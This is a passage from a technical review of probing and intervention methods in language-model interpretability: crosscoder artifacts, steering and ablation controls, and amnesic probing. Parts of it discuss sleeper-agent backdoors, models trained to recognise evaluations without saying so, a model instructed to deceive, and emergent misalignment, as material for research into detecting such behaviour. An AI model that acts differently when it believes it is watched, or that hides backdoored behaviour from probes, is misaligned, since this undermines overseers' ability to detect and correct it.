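chat activation ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j^chat

If d_j^base has almost zero length and d_j^chat does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Researchers might then conclude that chat training created it.

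*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that many such features in Gemma 2 2B came from how the crosscoder was trained. The usual training loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to each feature's strength and to the lengths of its two directions. The penalty keeps the number of active features small, but it can make features falsely appear new after fine-tuning in two ways.

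One is complete shrinkage, where the penalty removes a feature's direction from the base model although the feature is present there. A simplified case shows how. Let a feature have strength 1, and let its true contribution have length 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For a true length c, the crosscoder chooses the length a that minimises

(c − a)² + λa

where λ is the size of the penalty. The best choice is a = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the chat direction gets a length of 1.5 and the base direction gets zero. A feature that was merely weaker in the base model now looks entirely new.

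The other is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. The L1 penalty does little to prevent this, because it adds up the lengths of both directions whether they belong to one feature or two. The study found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Both problems almost disappeared with BatchTopK, a training method that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising their size. The chat-only features it finds are more likely to have been created by chat training. However, they come from a single small model, and the method describes a network only approximately.

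### Created, amplified, re-encoded or already present

The table classifies each case by the explanation that its evidence supports best.

| Signal | Classification | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 | Amplified, perhaps partly re-encoded | No transferred probes, and format may explain part of the signal |
| Unsafe requests in distilled and chat models | Already present, slightly amplified | Labels describe the requests, not the models' behaviour |
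| AI authorship, at the text tokens | Already present | Word counts separate the texts about as well |
| AI authorship, at the answer position | Re-encoded, weaker in some models | Random labels also cause re-encoding |
| Truth of negated statements | Already present, but related differently to the truth of ordinary statements | New probes were at the maximum score |
| Constant trace of narrow fine-tuning | Created or amplified | It does not separate one prompt from another |
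| Chat-only features found with BatchTopK | Possibly created | One small model |
| Defection in Anthropic's sleeper agents | Unresolved | No probe trained on the base model with labelled triggers |

These studies may have found few signals created by fine-tuning partly because of what they probed. Harmfulness, truth and authorship are properties of text, and representing them helps a pretrained model predict the next word. A model's own response to a request may be different. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem in which some post-training methods produced a distinct mechanism for refusal. None of these studies ran the most direct test for misbehaviour, which is to train a probe on the earlier model with labels from the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

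## Intervening on the probed direction

A sleeper agent whose trigger is the year 2024 may represent the year along two directions in its activations, one that affects whether it defects and one that affects only the dates it writes. A probe on either direction could predict defection perfectly, because both encode the year. Held-out scores, text-only baselines and comparison models cannot show which direction the probe has found, because they measure only prediction. Changing the activations along the probed direction while the model runs tests this directly.

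### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple α of the probe's direction û, scaled to length one, to the activation h:

h′ = h + αû

Ablation removes the component that the activation already has along that direction:

h′ = h − (h·û)û

Steering tests whether moving activations along the direction can change the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Barez and colleagues describe steering as a causality test for probes. The direction can be the probe's weight vector or a difference of means.

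Suppose activations have two coordinates. Every prompt that leads to misbehaviour has the activation (4, 4), and every other prompt has (0, 0). A probe with the direction (1, 0) scores the first coordinate, so it is always right. Steering a harmless prompt with α = 4 gives (4, 0), and ablating the direction on a prompt that leads to misbehaviour gives (0, 4). If later layers act on the first coordinate, steering causes misbehaviour and ablation prevents it. If they act on the second, neither intervention has any effect, because the probe predicts from a coordinate that the model does not use.

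Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who trained a probe on a language model's activations to predict whether the subject and verb should be singular or plural, then adjusted the activations using the probe's gradients. The adjustment had little effect on the model's general performance but improved its performance on sentences designed to test agreement.

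A failed attempt at steering is harder to interpret. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction to raise its success rate. These included the probe's weight vector and the difference between mean activations for successful and unsuccessful answers. Steering changed the outputs, but no method consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions. Even so, the model may still use the signal. A probe for success may detect how hard a question is, and making a hard question look easy does not give a model the knowledge to answer it.

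### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the ablation test for probes in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They reasoned that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task. To remove it, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats on what remains until no probe does better than guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the main test, the word was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy was 94% before the removal.

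"Amnesic Probing" removes the directions that encode a property from a model's representations and measures the drop in accuracy. It includes two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions for comparison. The second gives the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the drop.

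| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
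| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe for the start of a phrase was 85% accurate, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing the information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage removal caused.

A null result of this kind applies only to the layer tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last layer. When they hid the word from BERT and removed phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, performance fell most when the middle layers were changed, though the drop for phrase starts was small.

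The result for grammatical links is weak for a different reason, which is that removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations destroys almost everything, whichever directions they are. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one difference-of-means direction per class. The method of *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest change to the activations that gives every class the same mean. Each cell in the table gives the word accuracy after removing the property, followed by the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

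| Property | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removed 240 to 779 directions, and in two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. The other methods removed 12 to 45 directions, and with them, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions. BERT seems to use grammatical links, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 points in the original experiment.

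### When a new probe recovers the information

Many studies remove only a single probe's direction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that this cannot show whether a model needs the probed information, and proposes training a new probe on the ablated activations as a check.

Whether or not ablating a probed direction changes a model's behaviour, the result doesn't settle whether the model needs the information the probe reads, because another direction may carry the same information. Suppose both coordinates of the activation (4, 4) carry it and the probe reads only the first. Ablating (1, 0) turns (4, 4) into (0, 4), so the probe fails, but a new probe can read the second coordinate and predict just as well. If the model uses the first coordinate, its behaviour changes even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its behaviour stays the same even though it depends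 on that information.

Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s (parity), combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed the one direction that the original probe used, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 networks. On the bracket task, removing this direction reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe did as well as the old one. On the other two tasks, accuracy fell by at most 4.9%, which a researcher could have taken as evidence that the networks did not use the information.

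Removing many directions with INLP reversed that conclusion. For parity and permutations, networks lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 4%. On the bracket task, INLP removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random directions also greatly reduced accuracy. Jiang therefore compared the two methods at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% with INLP and 4% with random directions.

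In one network trained on parity, a new probe was only 51% accurate after INLP had removed 23 directions, yet the network still solved the task. The information may have survived in a form that no linear probe can detect. Later layers can also rebuild what an ablation removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Researchers should therefore try new probes at later layers as well as at the ablated one.

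Jiang's conclusion is too broad if it covers every ablation of a single direction. *LEACE* proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant, under any convex loss such as the one used in logistic regression, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. With two classes, removing one well-chosen direction is enough. In the example, the difference of means is (4, 4), and ablating it turns (4, 4) into (0, 0), which removes both copies at once. For two classes whose means differ by δ, the LEACE formula reduces to

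r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix. The fraction is on average exactly 1 higher for one class than for the other, so subtracting that multiple of δ closes the gap between the means.

This guarantee covers only the activations used to compute the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a logistic probe fitted to those same activations has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so testing whether the erasure worked requires new prompts. They also show that erasing one property can remove directions that predict an associated property. If a model misbehaves mostly on coding prompts, erasing the misbehaviour signal also erases part of what distinguishes code from other text. The misbehaviour might then stop because the model no longer represents the prompt as a coding task.

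### The features a probe weights most

A probe's direction combines many signals, and the model may use only some of them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. A truth probe at the last prompt token separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, each with a strength f_i and a direction d_i. They ranked the features in two ways:

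alignment with the probe = |w·d_i|

sensitivity of the output = average of |∂M/∂f_i|

Here w is the probe's weight vector and M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Alignment measures how strongly the probe responds to a feature, and sensitivity measures how much a small change in the feature's strength would change M.

The two rankings had little in common. They shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. That overlap is larger than chance would produce (0.02 and 2.4 features), but the rank correlation was only 0.10.

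The researchers then removed sets of 16 features, as well as the entire probe direction, and counted how many answers flipped.

| Removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Features to which the output is most sensitive | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Features chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6 | 0.40 |
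| Random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Entire probe direction | 18.1 | not given |

Features that ranked highly for the probe but not for the output also flipped about 6% of answers. A larger set of 54 features that ranked highly for both flipped 27%.

Removing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the output, although the title suggests that the model ignores it. The list of features with the largest weights was misleading because a feature can have a large weight but matter little if it is rarely active. Removing features chosen by both weight and activation strength flipped almost as many answers as removing the whole direction.

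The random features are a weak control because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so removing 16 at random hardly changes the activation. The comparison between the first two rows of the table is more convincing. The features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length and those high in both rankings made up 5.7%, yet removing the first group flipped half as many answers.

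Tiwari and colleagues also cite the direction of the flips as evidence of causal control. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so many more answers could flip in that direction. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%, so it did not make the model honest.

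### Directions taken from before fine-tuning

Interventions can also help show whether fine-tuning created a signal. If a direction from the base model triggers a behaviour that only the fine-tuned model has, fine-tuning must have built on something already in the base model.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked in its answers to 300 prompts. The researchers ran the same text through both models and averaged each model's layer 10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the overall average to get one direction for each model. The labels for both directions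 therefore came from the reasoning model's later behaviour.

Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model reliably made it backtrack, about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had.

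Multiplying the direction by the matrix that produces the next-token scores did not favour words like "wait", so the direction does not simply make those words more likely. It also had a much larger effect than five comparison interventions, including directions for other kinds of reasoning step. However, adding random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, in text that was still coherent, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model. The measure is a rough one that counts the words "wait" and "hmm", and it agreed less with GPT-4o's labels under strong steering.

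A direction can change a behaviour without predicting it well. This one worked poorly as a probe, since it was present in the activations at many tokens where no backtracking followed and sometimes absent where it did. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that can trigger backtracking.

The base model may still be able to backtrack, even though the intervention failed to make it do so. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes vectors that induce reasoning behaviours directly in a base model. It optimises each vector until the base model's next tokens match the reasoning model's. This can produce a vector that works even if the base model never produces a similar activation by itself, so success is weaker evidence of an existing representation than Ward and colleagues' averaged direction.

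*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the reverse design. It runs identical prompts through a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned copy, then adds the average difference between their activations to the base model to see whether it causes broad misbehaviour. This can show that the difference is enough to cause the behaviour, but not that the base model already represented the behaviour, because the difference includes whatever fine-tuning added.

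The origin of the direction matters in the same way for an experiment by Hua and colleagues. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced this behaviour. If the direction came from the model before this training, the result means that training tied the type hints to an existing representation of evaluation. If it came from the trained model, training may also have created the representation.

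Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The original model almost never wrote the symbol. They steered the trained model with a difference-of-means direction taken from the original model using contrasting prompts from Hua and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the symbol and the AUROC of the same direction used as a probe just before the reasoning began.

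| Prompts | No steering (%) | Towards evaluation (%) | Towards deployment (%) | AUROC as a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 0.477 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 56.4 | 0.2 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 4.8 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 0.443 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 0.931 |

On the first three sets, intervening on the direction strongly changed how often the model wrote the symbol, but the direction predicted the symbol no better than chance. The high AUROC on BBH is weak evidence that the direction itself predicts the symbol, because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

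The direction may predict poorly because it came from contrasting prompts that state outright whether the model is being tested. On ordinary prompts, the trained model responded mainly to the format of test questions. Steering also added a vector 10% to 12% as long as the activation at each of six layers, which may be much more than ordinary prompts differ along this direction. The best of ten probes from the original model had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across the four sets.

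### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to the activations can alter a model's behaviour, so an intervention on the probed direction needs to be compared with the same intervention on random directions. A steering control adds a random vector of the same length at the same layers and tokens, and an ablation control removes the same number of random directions.

Random directions can be too weak a control, because they mostly miss the directions along which activations vary most. Jiang therefore also ablated random directions along which activations varied as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20%. This reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the amount of variation removed does not explain the damage from ablating the probe's direction. A null result is uninformative if activations barely vary along the ablated direction. This was the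 case in a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, where activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so ablating it removed almost nothing.

A direction for an unrelated property is a useful additional control, because it has a meaning and the model may well use it. Esakkiraja and colleagues, for example, tested a truth direction, which flipped no tool calls. If an unrelated direction changes the behaviour as much as the probe's direction does, the effect is not specific to what the probe detects.

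The model's output must also stay coherent after the intervention. If an ablation leaves a sleeper agent unable to write working code, the agent can't insert a vulnerability, so the ablation would appear to have removed the backdoor. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted flips only where the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. That check is enough for one-word answers, but for code, researchers would need to confirm that the programs still run and that the model performs as well as before on prompts without the trigger.

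Finally, an intervention meant to test a probe's forecast should change only the activation the probe scored. For a probe at the end of the prompt, this tests whether that activation affects what the model does next. Steering every token of the response, as in the tool-call experiments, does not isolate that effect.
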